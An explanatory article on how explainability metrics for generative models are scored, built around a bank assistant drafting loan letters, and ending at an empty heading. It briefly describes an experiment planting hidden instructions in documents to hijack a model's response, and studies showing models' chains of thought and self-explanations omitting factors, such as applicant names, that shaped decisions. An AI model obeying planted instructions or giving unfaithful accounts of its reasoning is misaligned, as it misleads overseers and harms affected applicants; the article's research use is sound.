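# Explainability metrics for generative models: what they measure and whether they help operators

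## What is being explained, and what a score could measure

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, code or images. An explanation of such a model is any account of why it produced a given output, and an explainability metric is a procedure for scoring the quality of that account numerically. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on all kinds of explainable AI and found 362 publications on metrics that need no human subjects, which they sorted into 41 families. No single metric has become standard. People mean several different things by a "good" explanation, and researchers built most of the older methods for models that choose a label from a short list, which is much easier to explain than a page of prose.

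Suppose a bank uses a text assistant to draft replies to loan applicants. For each application, the model receives a prompt containing the bank's instructions, its lending policy, the applicant's form and her covering message. A caseworker checks each draft before it goes out. One applicant's existing repayments take up 43 per cent of her income, and her form shows a four-month gap in employment. The assistant drafts a refusal on the ground that her repayments exceed the policy's limit of 40 per cent. Staff may waive that limit, and the caseworker has seen the assistant propose a waiver for similar applicants, so she wants to know why this draft is a refusal.

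### The forms an explanation can take

The bank's tools could show her a highlight, which colours the passages of the prompt most strongly where they contributed most to the refusal. The colouring is based on an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the prompt contributed. The tools could also show citations, which link a sentence of the draft to a clause of the lending policy. Attribution can also be applied to the training data, to identify which of the bank's past letters pushed the model towards this wording. One technique for this is the influence function, which estimates how the model's parameters and errors would change if a single training example were given more weight. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have scaled it to models of up to 52 billion parameters.

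Other explanations are written in sentences. The caseworker can ask the model for its reasons and get a self-explanation, which may come before or after the answer. If the model writes out its reasoning before it drafts the letter, she can read that chain of thought. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) points out that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to improve model performance, and that their use as explanations came second.

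An explanation can also draw on the model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that decomposes these activations into many directions, called features, and a person or another model then writes a short description of each feature. The caseworker might learn that a feature described as "unstable employment" was strongly active while the model generated the refusal.

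These forms of explanation differ in how much they specify about what the model did. A highlight marks a passage without showing how the model used it. A self-explanation gives a full account, but the way the model produces that account doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

### Four qualities that come apart

The standard treatment of that last problem is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. They criticized the literature for conflating the two, and gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful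 may be the worst case, because it invites unwarranted confidence.

Two further qualities matter to the bank. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a reader's performance on a stated task. Grounding is whether the documents supplied to the model support what it wrote. Many commercial products call grounding "faithfulness", but the two are different.

Suppose the employment gap tipped the draft into a refusal, so that without the gap on the form, the model nearly always proposes a waiver. A self-explanation that mentions only the 43 per cent is then plausible and grounded, since the form and the policy both support it, but it is unfaithful because it omits the gap. If the model had instead written that the applicant's income fell last year, which the form does not show, the explanation would have been plausible but neither grounded nor faithful, and the caseworker might have sent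 a draft she would otherwise have queried. An explanation can also be grounded without being plausible or faithful. For example, the assistant might quote a dense clause on how the bank calculates repayments. The clause is genuine and supports the figure in the letter, but the model would have written the same letter without it, and the caseworker cannot understand it.

An explanation can be faithful but look wrong and be of no use to its reader. Suppose the highlight falls on the version code in the corner of the form, and the code really does influence the model. The caseworker takes the highlight for a glitch and checks the draft as she would have anyway. An engineer might use the same highlight to trace a fault in the training letters within the hour, so usefulness depends on the reader and the task. Dembinsky and colleagues add that someone who sees a strange-looking explanation cannot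 tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. A sensible-looking explanation is no safer, since the model and the explanation may both be wrong.

A thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is correct and do better at their task. Yet every highlight is, by design, a false account of the model. A caseworker who noticed the pattern could use it to tell which outputs were correct without finding any of the highlights convincing.

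From this they concluded that user performance is not evidence of faithfulness, and that human judgement should play no part in scoring faithfulness, a rule that others dispute. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject human-written "correct" explanations as a standard, because these describe what a model should do, while a faithful explanation of a mistake should reveal the mistake.

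Something else then has to stand in for the reasoning process, which nobody can observe directly. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests then in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

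Highlights, and tests that delete the highlighted words, both depend on the last of these assumptions. That assumption looks doubtful in the loan case, where the employment gap may count against the applicant only because her repayments are high. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the assumptions. They expected that a determined critic could find a counterexample to any method, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information. They asked for graded scores of how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

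*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the steps that matter in a chain of thought can be identified by reading it. To measure a step's effect, the researchers had the model finish its answer 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. The first instance had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to about 94 per cent. Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. The experiments used mostly small models on mathematics problems, so the figures will not carry over to loan letters.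 The difficulty probably will, because a caseworker reading a chain of thought also has only the text to go on.

### Three levels of evaluation

Whatever quality a score is meant to capture, evaluators have to decide whether to involve people in the measurement. The usual scheme comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Its labels use "grounded" to mean "based on", which is unrelated to grounding as defined above.

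Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for quality and involves no people. The bank's engineers might delete the highlighted passage and measure how far the probability of the refusal falls. In human-grounded evaluation, laypeople do a simplified task. They choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out what change to the input would produce a different output. The bank could show volunteers an application with its highlights and have them guess whether the draft was a refusal. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do all or part of the real task. Caseworkers would check real drafts with and without explanations, and the bank would count the bad drafts they caught. At this level, Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with human-written explanations.

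Scoring explanations with a formula costs far less than testing them with experts, which is why formulas are popular. But Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formulas most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of explanation in question, though they made exceptions for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. To find out which proxies suit which tasks, they proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, which they conceded would be expensive to fill in. One suggested source of tasks was a collection of loan-discrimination cases in which the system's output has to assist a lawyer. Eight years later, Simone Stumpf still complained that many studies never test their explanations on people. Her talk is included in Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), *Explainability in Focus*,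 the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Without such tests, a high functional score shows little more than that an explanation satisfies the formula.

### Why generated text is harder to explain than a label

Had the bank bought a classifier, a model that returns "approve" or "decline" with a probability, there would be one number to explain. A letter is not a number, and attribution methods need one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that converts text into a number a scalarizer. When the model's probabilities are available, they use the average log-probability of the original output. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ, that is

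S(x) = (1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

In a toy example, the words of the reply "We cannot lend now" have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, so S, the average log probability, is −0.28 using natural logarithms. If deleting the employment gap from the prompt lowers the probability of "cannot" to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, S drops to −0.80, a change of 0.52. In a 200-word letter, the same drop in that word's probability would change S by only about 0.01, although it would still turn a refusal into an offer. When an operator can see only the output text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead score how similar the new output is to the old one. Long prompts are a separate problem because each altered prompt requires another run of the model, so their method scores whole sentences first and moves to phrases or words only where that seems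 worthwhile.

Another approach is to treat each output word as a separate classification and add up the results. *Usable XAI* (2024) warns that the scores for different output words are not comparable, because function words such as "the" and "is" often receive far larger scores than the nouns and verbs that carry the meaning.

A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. Which of them should get the credit depends on what one wants explained. On 120 trivia-style questions put to one small model, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the attribution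 and the user's question 25 per cent. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and in a full letter the model's own words would make up far more of the input. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such figures that the prompt did not matter. When a summary contains an invented fact, attribution over all the preceding text may lead an engineer to examine how the model continues its own sentences, while attribution over the source document alone may lead the same engineer to a misleading passage there. Nguyen therefore wants every set of scores to come with a statement of the quantity explained, what the analyst held fixed, the target output, the generation process and the features eligible for credit.

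Sampling adds a difficulty that classifiers do not have. Language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same application may get a refusal on one run and a waiver on the next. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, observe that a new random seed can change the output and with it the entire explanation. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain of thought is therefore inadequate for causal claims, which require regenerating the text many times from chosen points.

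One experiment by Macar and colleagues resembles the loan case. They had a model decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and varied only the name on the résumé, which suggested a man or a woman, Black or White. They picked eight prompts on which the model wavered, saying yes about 46 per cent of the time on average, and generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified pushed the decision strongly towards a no. Models virtually never mention the name as a factor, but the researchers found that it changed which considerations came up. Someone reading a single chain would see a respectable reason that did influence the decision, but no sign that the name had made that reason more likely to appear.

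Finally, many different letters would have been acceptable, so "why this one?" is incomplete. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the social sciences, reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen, called the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) makes the same point about hiring. The reason a firm hired someone rather than nobody differs from the reason it hired that person rather than a rival.

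*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applies the idea to language models, which choose each token from tens of thousands. It explains the difference between the chosen token's score and a foil's, rather than the chosen token's score alone. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", an ordinary attribution for "barking" tends to credit the preceding word, "from", which shows only that a verb in "-ing" was needed grammatically. With "crying" as the foil, the credit goes to "dog", and with "walking" as the foil, it goes to "stop". The caseworker's question likewise depends on the foil. The caseworker could ask why the draft is a refusal rather than a waiver, why it cites repayments rather than employment, or why it is curt rather than kind, and the three answers may be unrelated.

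### Operators, readers and what they want explanations for

The bank is the operator, meaning that it deploys and runs the model and is responsible for what the model does. A reader is whoever uses an explanation, which may be the caseworker, an engineer, an auditor, the applicant, or a second model that stands in for one of them. A score obtained with one reader may not hold for another.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system doesn't need explaining if its errors have no significant consequences or if, like systems for sorting post, it has proved reliable over long use. Lending meets neither condition, and they use it as an example of a task in which fairness may be too abstract to encode in full. An operator like the bank can use explanations for at least four purposes, which call for different qualities.

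The engineer's job is debugging. Stumpf and colleagues would test an explanation by comparing how much engineers improve the model with and without it, since they might improve the model anyway. The caseworker has to decide when to rely on a draft. An explanation only has to be useful for that decision, so even the punctuation highlights would pass.

Explanations of single letters would not be enough for an audit. An auditor wants to know whether the assistant treats applicants properly in general, so these explanations serve mainly as leads. For audits, Stumpf and colleagues set aside user performance and reliance. They prioritize the auditor's actual understanding, explanations that are stable and faithful to the model, and coverage of as many cases as possible. Outcomes are a limited check, because nobody learns whether an applicant the bank refused would have repaid. The people harmed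 are also usually absent from the process, often because they do not know that anything went wrong.

The remaining job is to give the applicant reasons, and these may not have to be the model's reasons. In another talk from the seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. By that standard, citing the 43 per cent figure is enough. It would be enough by most standards if the policy required a refusal above 40 per cent. But staff can waive the limit, and if the employment gap kept the assistant from proposing a waiver, the applicant has received a true and well-documented reason without learning the one fact she might have contested.

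## Scoring which parts of the prompt mattered

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores, so evaluators usually test a method's scores by experiment. They remove the highest-scoring parts of the prompt and measure how much less probable the model's original output becomes. If the scores are right, the probability should fall sharply, but it should hardly change when evaluators remove everything else instead.

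### Deleting the top parts, or keeping only them

Suppose the bank's engineers test the refusal letter by scoring five sentences from the applicant's form and covering message, leaving the instructions and the lending policy in place. With all five sentences present, the tokens of the refusal have an average probability of 0.80. An attribution method ranks the sentence about repayments first and the sentence about the employment gap second. The engineers delete both and recompute the probabilities for the original refusal, without generating a new one. The average falls to 0.30. When they restore those two and delete the other three, it is 0.70.

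DeYoung and colleagues gave these two tests their standard names in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which human annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. Write s(x) for the model's score for its original output given the prompt x, and R for the parts that the explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

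A good explanation has high comprehensiveness but, despite the name, low sufficiency, because sufficiency is the amount lost when only R remains. For the bank, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

The comprehensiveness of 0.50 supports the claim that this letter depended on something in the two sentences, but it doesn't measure how much each sentence contributed. It also doesn't show that the applicant would have got a waiver without them, since the model might have written a different refusal. The sufficiency of 0.10 supports the claim that the other three sentences add little once these two are present, which doesn't mean the two are necessary. If the covering message had repeated both facts, deleting the two sentences would have changed almost nothing, and comprehensiveness would have been near zero.

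The two measures catch different faults. For the self-explanation that cites only the repayments, deleting that one sentence from the prompt lowers the average to 0.35. Its comprehensiveness is therefore 0.45, almost as good as for the pair, and an engineer who looked only at this score would pass it. But keeping only that sentence gives an average of just 0.33, because the model usually proposes a waiver when it sees high repayments and no employment gap. Sufficiency is then 0.47, a bad score, which shows that the explanation has left something out.

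Both figures also depend on how many parts R contains, since deleting more text generally does more damage. Deletion and insertion curves avoid the need to choose a number. To draw a deletion curve, the engineers remove the sentences one at a time, highest-scoring first, and plot the probability after each removal. In the example, the probability starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.35, 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25. With the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.34, and lower is better. An insertion curve starts with all five sentences removed and restores them in the same order, giving 0.25, 0.33, 0.70, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.80. Its area is 0.61, and higher is better. The jump from 0.33 to 0.70 when the second sentence returns shows that the two sentences work together.

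Researchers still use this pair of tests on recent language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, zeroes out either the top-ranked tokens or all the others in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

All of these tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity also uses their size. In the form that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give for it,

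infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a change to the input. For text, I can be a list with a 1 for each deleted part and a 0 for each part that stays, so φ·I is the sum of the deleted parts' scores. The formula compares that sum with the actual fall in the model's score, and a lower result is better.

Suppose each sentence's score is the fall in probability when the engineers delete it alone, which is 0.45 for the repayments and 0.40 for the gap. The scores predict a fall of 0.85 when both are deleted, but the actual fall is 0.50, giving a squared error of about 0.12. The scores are exact for single deletions but far too high for the pair, because deleting either sentence already undoes most of the refusal. The three measures assess different things, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of them can rank the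 same explanations in opposite orders.

### Scoring a whole response with ContextCite

For generated text, the natural choice of s is the log-probability of the response. The best-known method based on it is *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which is designed to find the parts of the supplied documents that caused a statement, as opposed to the parts that support it. If the assistant misreads a clause of the lending policy, that clause caused the resulting sentence even though nothing in the policy supports it.

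They use two measures. The first is the top-k log-probability drop:

top-k drop = log p(response | all sources) − log p(response | all sources except the k highest-scoring)

A source here is usually a sentence. The measure is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. It adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, so long responses produce large drops. If the probability of every token in a 100-token letter fell from 0.80 to 0.30, the drop would be 98. Other researchers divide by the number of tokens, which would make the same drop 0.98. Figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

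The second measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues devised for attribution to training data. The evaluator removes many random sets of sources. For each set, the scores of the remaining sources are added up as a prediction, and the evaluator measures the actual probability of the original response. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, so it is 1 if they come in the same order. Suppose the bank's five sentences have scores of 0.45 (repayments), 0.40 (gap), 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, and the engineers try four removals:

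| Sentences removed | Sum of remaining scores | Measured probability |
|---|---|---|
| One minor sentence | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| The gap and one minor sentence | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| The repayments and one minor sentence | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| The repayments and the gap | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The removals fall in the same order in both columns, so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though the scores greatly exaggerate the effect of removing the top two together. A high LDS means that the scores are good at ranking removals by how much damage they do, but the scores may still be wrong about the amount.

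ContextCite computes its scores by fitting a simple model to the effects of such removals. It drops each sentence with probability one half, measures the probability p of the original response, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then converts each p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, and fits a linear regression that sets most weights to zero. The weights are the attribution scores. A few runs are enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which had most of the influence on the response.

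Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about whole Wikipedia articles, which averaged 166 sentences, questions that require combining several documents, and news articles to summarize. They generated the responses with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They compared ContextCite with deleting one sentence at a time ("leave-one-out") and with methods based on gradients, similarity of meaning, and attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all of them on both measures. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so an operator cannot assume that an attribution method validated on one model will work on another.

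This test somewhat favors ContextCite, because ContextCite fits its scores to random removals and the LDS then checks them against more random removals. The LDS can test whether a few weights summarize the effects of deletion, but it cannot show that deletion is the right thing to summarize. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, so they knew what had caused it. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 85 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the attack and the model, although two of the three test sets had only about 20 prompts each.

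The method is known to work poorly when several sources contain the same fact, because the response changes only if all of them are removed, and a sum of separate scores cannot represent that. It can also miss a source that affects a sentence through earlier parts of the response. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no source, because the first sentence stays in place and is enough to predict it. Refusal letters have the same problem because once the model has written "we are unable to offer you a loan", much of the rest follows regardless of what the form says, so the engineers should score the opening sentence separately. Scoring words instead of sentences also lowers the LDS, possibly because words depend on each other more.

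### What has improved since ContextCite

The clearest improvement is that explanations take less compute. ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs of the model for every response it explains. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) replaces most of those runs with a single round of training. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, components that each compute their own attention weights, and only some of them track what the model is using. The paper's method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. After that, it explains a new response in less than half the time of one run of the model. Its top-5 drops and LDS were comparable to those of a regression fitted separately to each response with many removals. AT2 can also attribute a final answer to sentences in the model's chain of thought.

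*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) chooses which sources to remove by focusing each run on those that look most promising so far. In one of its comparisons, removing the three sources it ranked highest lowered the average log-probability by 0.99, compared with 0.72 for ContextCite's top three. But SHAP, an older method that averages each part's effect over many combinations of the others, also achieved a drop of 0.99.

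*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It tests ContextCite and three rivals on three main datasets with three models: Llama 3 8B, which the original tests had also used, and two newer Qwen3 models. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations, ranging from 0.77 to 0.97, but it did not always produce the largest drop in log-probability. With Qwen3-8B answering questions about Wikipedia articles, removing the top source lowered the log-probability by 62 for ContextCite and by 100 for AttriBoT, a fast approximation to leave-one-out. With Llama 3 8B, the drops were 64 for ContextCite and 39 for AttriBoT. Exact leave-one-out always finds the largest drop when k is 1, so AttriBoT's approximation must have lost accuracy in the Llama test. Later methods take less compute than ContextCite, and some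 produce larger drops on some models, but none has clearly replaced it.

Trinh and colleagues focused more on a problem that all four methods share. They trained models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them contexts in which half the passages came from that collection and half were new. Each method ranked the passages quite differently after the training. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives the top places the most weight and where 1 means the same order. The researchers also adapted the methods to detect whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights, but the results were close to chance.

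Whether this makes the scores wrong depends on what "contributed" means. Suppose the bank trained its assistant on thousands of old letters that mention the 40 per cent limit. Deleting the limit from the prompt might then change nothing, giving it a score near zero. That score would be correct for the text of the prompt, but an auditor could easily conclude that the assistant ignores the lending policy when it has memorized it. A low score alone never shows that a model did not rely on the information in a passage.

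### Deleted text is not normal text

The main objection to removal-based metrics is that deletion produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, so its response to them may reveal little about how it handled the original. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The problem is worse with the loan form. If the engineers delete the repayments, the model may ask for the missing figure instead of refusing the loan. The probability of the refusal then falls because the form looks incomplete, and the engineers would attribute to the repayments an effect caused partly by their absence from the form. Sufficiency is even more prone to this problem because it removes most of the input.

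One solution is to retrain the model on the damaged inputs, so that they no longer differ from its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They deleted the pixels ranked most important from every training and test image, trained a new classifier, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Many popular attribution methods did no better than picking pixels at random. But the retrained classifier is a different model, and it may have learned to use information that the original did not. The test therefore shows which pixels carry information about the right answer, but the original classifier may not have used those pixels. Retraining a large language model for every explanation method would also be far too expensive for an operator, and impossible for an operator that rents its model.

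Another option is to replace the deleted text with something natural. Zhao and Shan's attribution method, ReAGent (2024), uses a second language model to fill in the blanks. The bank's engineers could do the same by hand, changing "a four-month gap in employment" to "continuous employment since 2019". This keeps the form complete and tests the comparison the caseworker cares about. However, the result then depends on the replacement, since the refusal might stand with a one-month gap but not with continuous employment. A model that fills in the blanks may also reproduce the deleted fact from the surrounding text, which would make an important sentence look irrelevant.

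A third approach damages the input more gently. Zhao and Shan proposed "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that keep or blank out each token at random, with a probability set by its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that soft sufficiency favors methods that give high scores overall, because they keep more words and so preserve the output better. On a set of film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several standard gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better, and the gradient methods got less than 0.09.

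Huang and Chan fix this by raising every score to a power chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words, and they repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent. Random scores lost their advantage on sufficiency, but most methods beat them only when more than half of the words were kept. On the comprehensiveness test, at least two of the eight methods averaged below random on each of the two models. The models may need most of the context to do the task at all, or the methods may put the top words in the wrong order, and the experiment does not show which. Huang and Chan acknowledge that blanking out a token's internal representation is also unnatural.

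None of these replies removes the objection completely. Natural replacement is probably the most practical for an operator, since it needs no access to the model's internals and engineers can read the altered prompt to check that it makes sense. Any such test should include random scores, because without them a comprehensiveness of 0.50 might only show that the model is sensitive to missing text.

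### When the operator sees only the output

The methods so far require the operator to look up the probability of a given response, which many operators cannot do. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments in *Surrogate Fidelity* because users cannot see those models' token probabilities. Without these probabilities, the operator has to generate new outputs from the altered prompt and compare them with the old ones.

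The simplest comparison is whether the decision changed. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, define comprehensiveness and sufficiency this way for classifiers, by counting how often the predicted label changes or stays the same. They also delete the same number of tokens for every explanation they compare. The bank could sort its letters into refusals and waivers and apply the same method. Unlike a comparison of probabilities, this would not count a reworded refusal as a change.

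Because a generative model's output varies from run to run, one sampled answer per prompt is not enough to show which parts mattered. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) divides a prompt into three components, removes one at a time, and counts how many of five sampled answers differ from the model's usual answer. One prompt asks how many hours a jigsaw puzzle will take and adds an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. The model ignored the instruction every time, and removing it changed none of the five answers, though a reader of the prompt might well have guessed that such an odd instruction would matter.

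Five samples can reveal a large effect but will often miss a small one. If removing a component changed the answer one time in ten, five samples would show no change 59 per cent of the time. If the bank generates 50 letters with a sentence and 50 without it, and about half the letters are refusals, the difference between the two refusal rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so an effect smaller than about 20 points could easily be chance. Testing five sentences this way takes 300 letters: 50 from the full prompt and 50 with each sentence removed.

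If the outputs do not fall into neat categories, the operator can compare their meaning. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, swap one token of the prompt for a close neighbour and sample many outputs from both versions. They convert each output to a vector that represents its meaning, then test whether the new outputs differ from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other. The test gives an effect size and a p-value for each token. They demonstrate it on worked examples but do not compare it with rival methods. The test also measures sensitivity only to small changes. Changing a four-month gap to a five-month one may not affect a letter that depends heavily on there being a gap. Measures of similar meaning may also miss the difference between "we can offer you a loan" and "we cannot offer you a loan", which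 share nearly all their words.

A cheaper option is to compute attributions on an open model and hope they hold for the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested this with eleven models, mostly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. They deleted one sentence at a time and checked how well the effects on one model predicted the effects on another. Between open models and closed ones that reveal some probabilities, the median r² (the share of variation explained) was 0.40 for these effects and 0.67 for the models' answers, so models that give the same answer often rely on different sentences. Attention patterns were nearly identical across the open models but barely predicted the effects of deletion.

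A stand-in model was more accurate when one sentence strongly supported the answer. In those cases, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for counting shared words. On the remaining prompts, it was correct 47 per cent of the time. These were short classification tasks, and there is no reason to expect better results for a whole letter. An operator whose model does not provide probabilities also cannot run this check directly, and would first have to validate the stand-in against sampled outputs.

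### Heat maps for generated images

For image generators, the question becomes which words of the prompt produced which parts of the picture. Models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and clean it up in steps. At each step, cross-attention layers compute a weight between every word and every patch of the image. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu et al., 2022) adds up these weights over the steps and layers and enlarges the result to the size of the image to produce a heat map for each word.

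Researchers scored the maps by comparing them with the outlines of objects. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the map and the object share divided by the total area they cover. If an object covers 200 patches, the highlighted part of the map covers 250, and 150 patches are in both, the score is 150/(200 + 250 − 150) = 0.5. In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to newer generators and reported better overlap than earlier attention maps had achieved.

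A high overlap shows that the map for "dog" falls on the dog, where a person would expect it, so overlap is mainly a test of plausibility. It does not show that the word "dog" caused those pixels, or that it had no effect elsewhere. In the prompt "a dog on a beach", the word "beach" may well change the colour of the dog's coat and the light on it. A faithful map for "beach" would then include the dog and score lower as a result. Tang and colleagues found that the maps for adjectives spread well beyond the nouns they describe. Overlap scoring treats this as an error, but the maps may be accurate for a model in which one adjective affects the whole scene. The tests in *ConceptAttention* use photographs that the model did not generate, so they show that the model can locate a dog but do not explain how it generates one.

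*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross-Attention Control* (Hertz et al., 2022) provides some causal evidence that cross-attention matters. Hertz and colleagues reused the attention maps from one image when generating another from an edited prompt, and the new image largely kept the old layout. This supports the idea that the maps help control where things go, but not that any one heat map shows a word's full effect. A closer equivalent of comprehensiveness would be to remove or replace a word, regenerate the image from the same starting noise, and check whether the changes fall where the map showed high attention. Deletion has side effects here too, since removing one word can rearrange the whole image. Replacing "dog" with "cat" disturbs the image less, but tests only what made the animal a dog rather than a cat.

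## Scoring links to sources and training data

A citation is easier to check than a highlight, because the caseworker can open the clause and see whether it supports the sentence. Most citation metrics automate this check, so they measure a kind of grounding. A citation can pass even if the model never used the clause.

### Citation precision and recall

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave the standard definitions as part of a benchmark called ALCE. The system under test answers questions from retrieved passages and cites them sentence by sentence. A second model then judges whether the cited passages imply the sentence. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the passages P imply the sentence s, and 0 if they do not. For a sentence s that cites the set of passages C:

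- **Citation recall** is 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise. A response's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation c if its sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, meaning that it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations manage without it. A response's precision is the average over its citations.

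Suppose the bank's refusal letter has three sentences and four citations:

| Sentence | Cited documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your repayments take up 43 per cent of your income, above our limit of 40 per cent. | Application form, limit clause, privacy clause | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| You may apply again after six months, and this will not affect your credit record. | Reapplication clause | 0 | 0 |
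| Several charities offer free debt advice. | None | 0 | – |

The letter's recall is 1/3 and its precision is 2/4. The opening sentence needs the form, which gives the 43 per cent, and the limit clause, which gives the 40, but not the privacy clause. The sentence citing the reapplication clause is only half supported, because the clause covers the six months but not credit records. It scores the same as an invented sentence. The sentence about charities may well be true, but it counts as a failure because it has no citation.

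Gao and colleagues count both citations when two clauses each state the whole claim, since readers may want corroboration. They also found that a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top retrieved passage and citing it, which is why ALCE also scores the answer's fluency and correctness. A letter that only quoted the lending policy would score very well on citations but give the applicant no information about her case.

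### Results from 2025 and 2026

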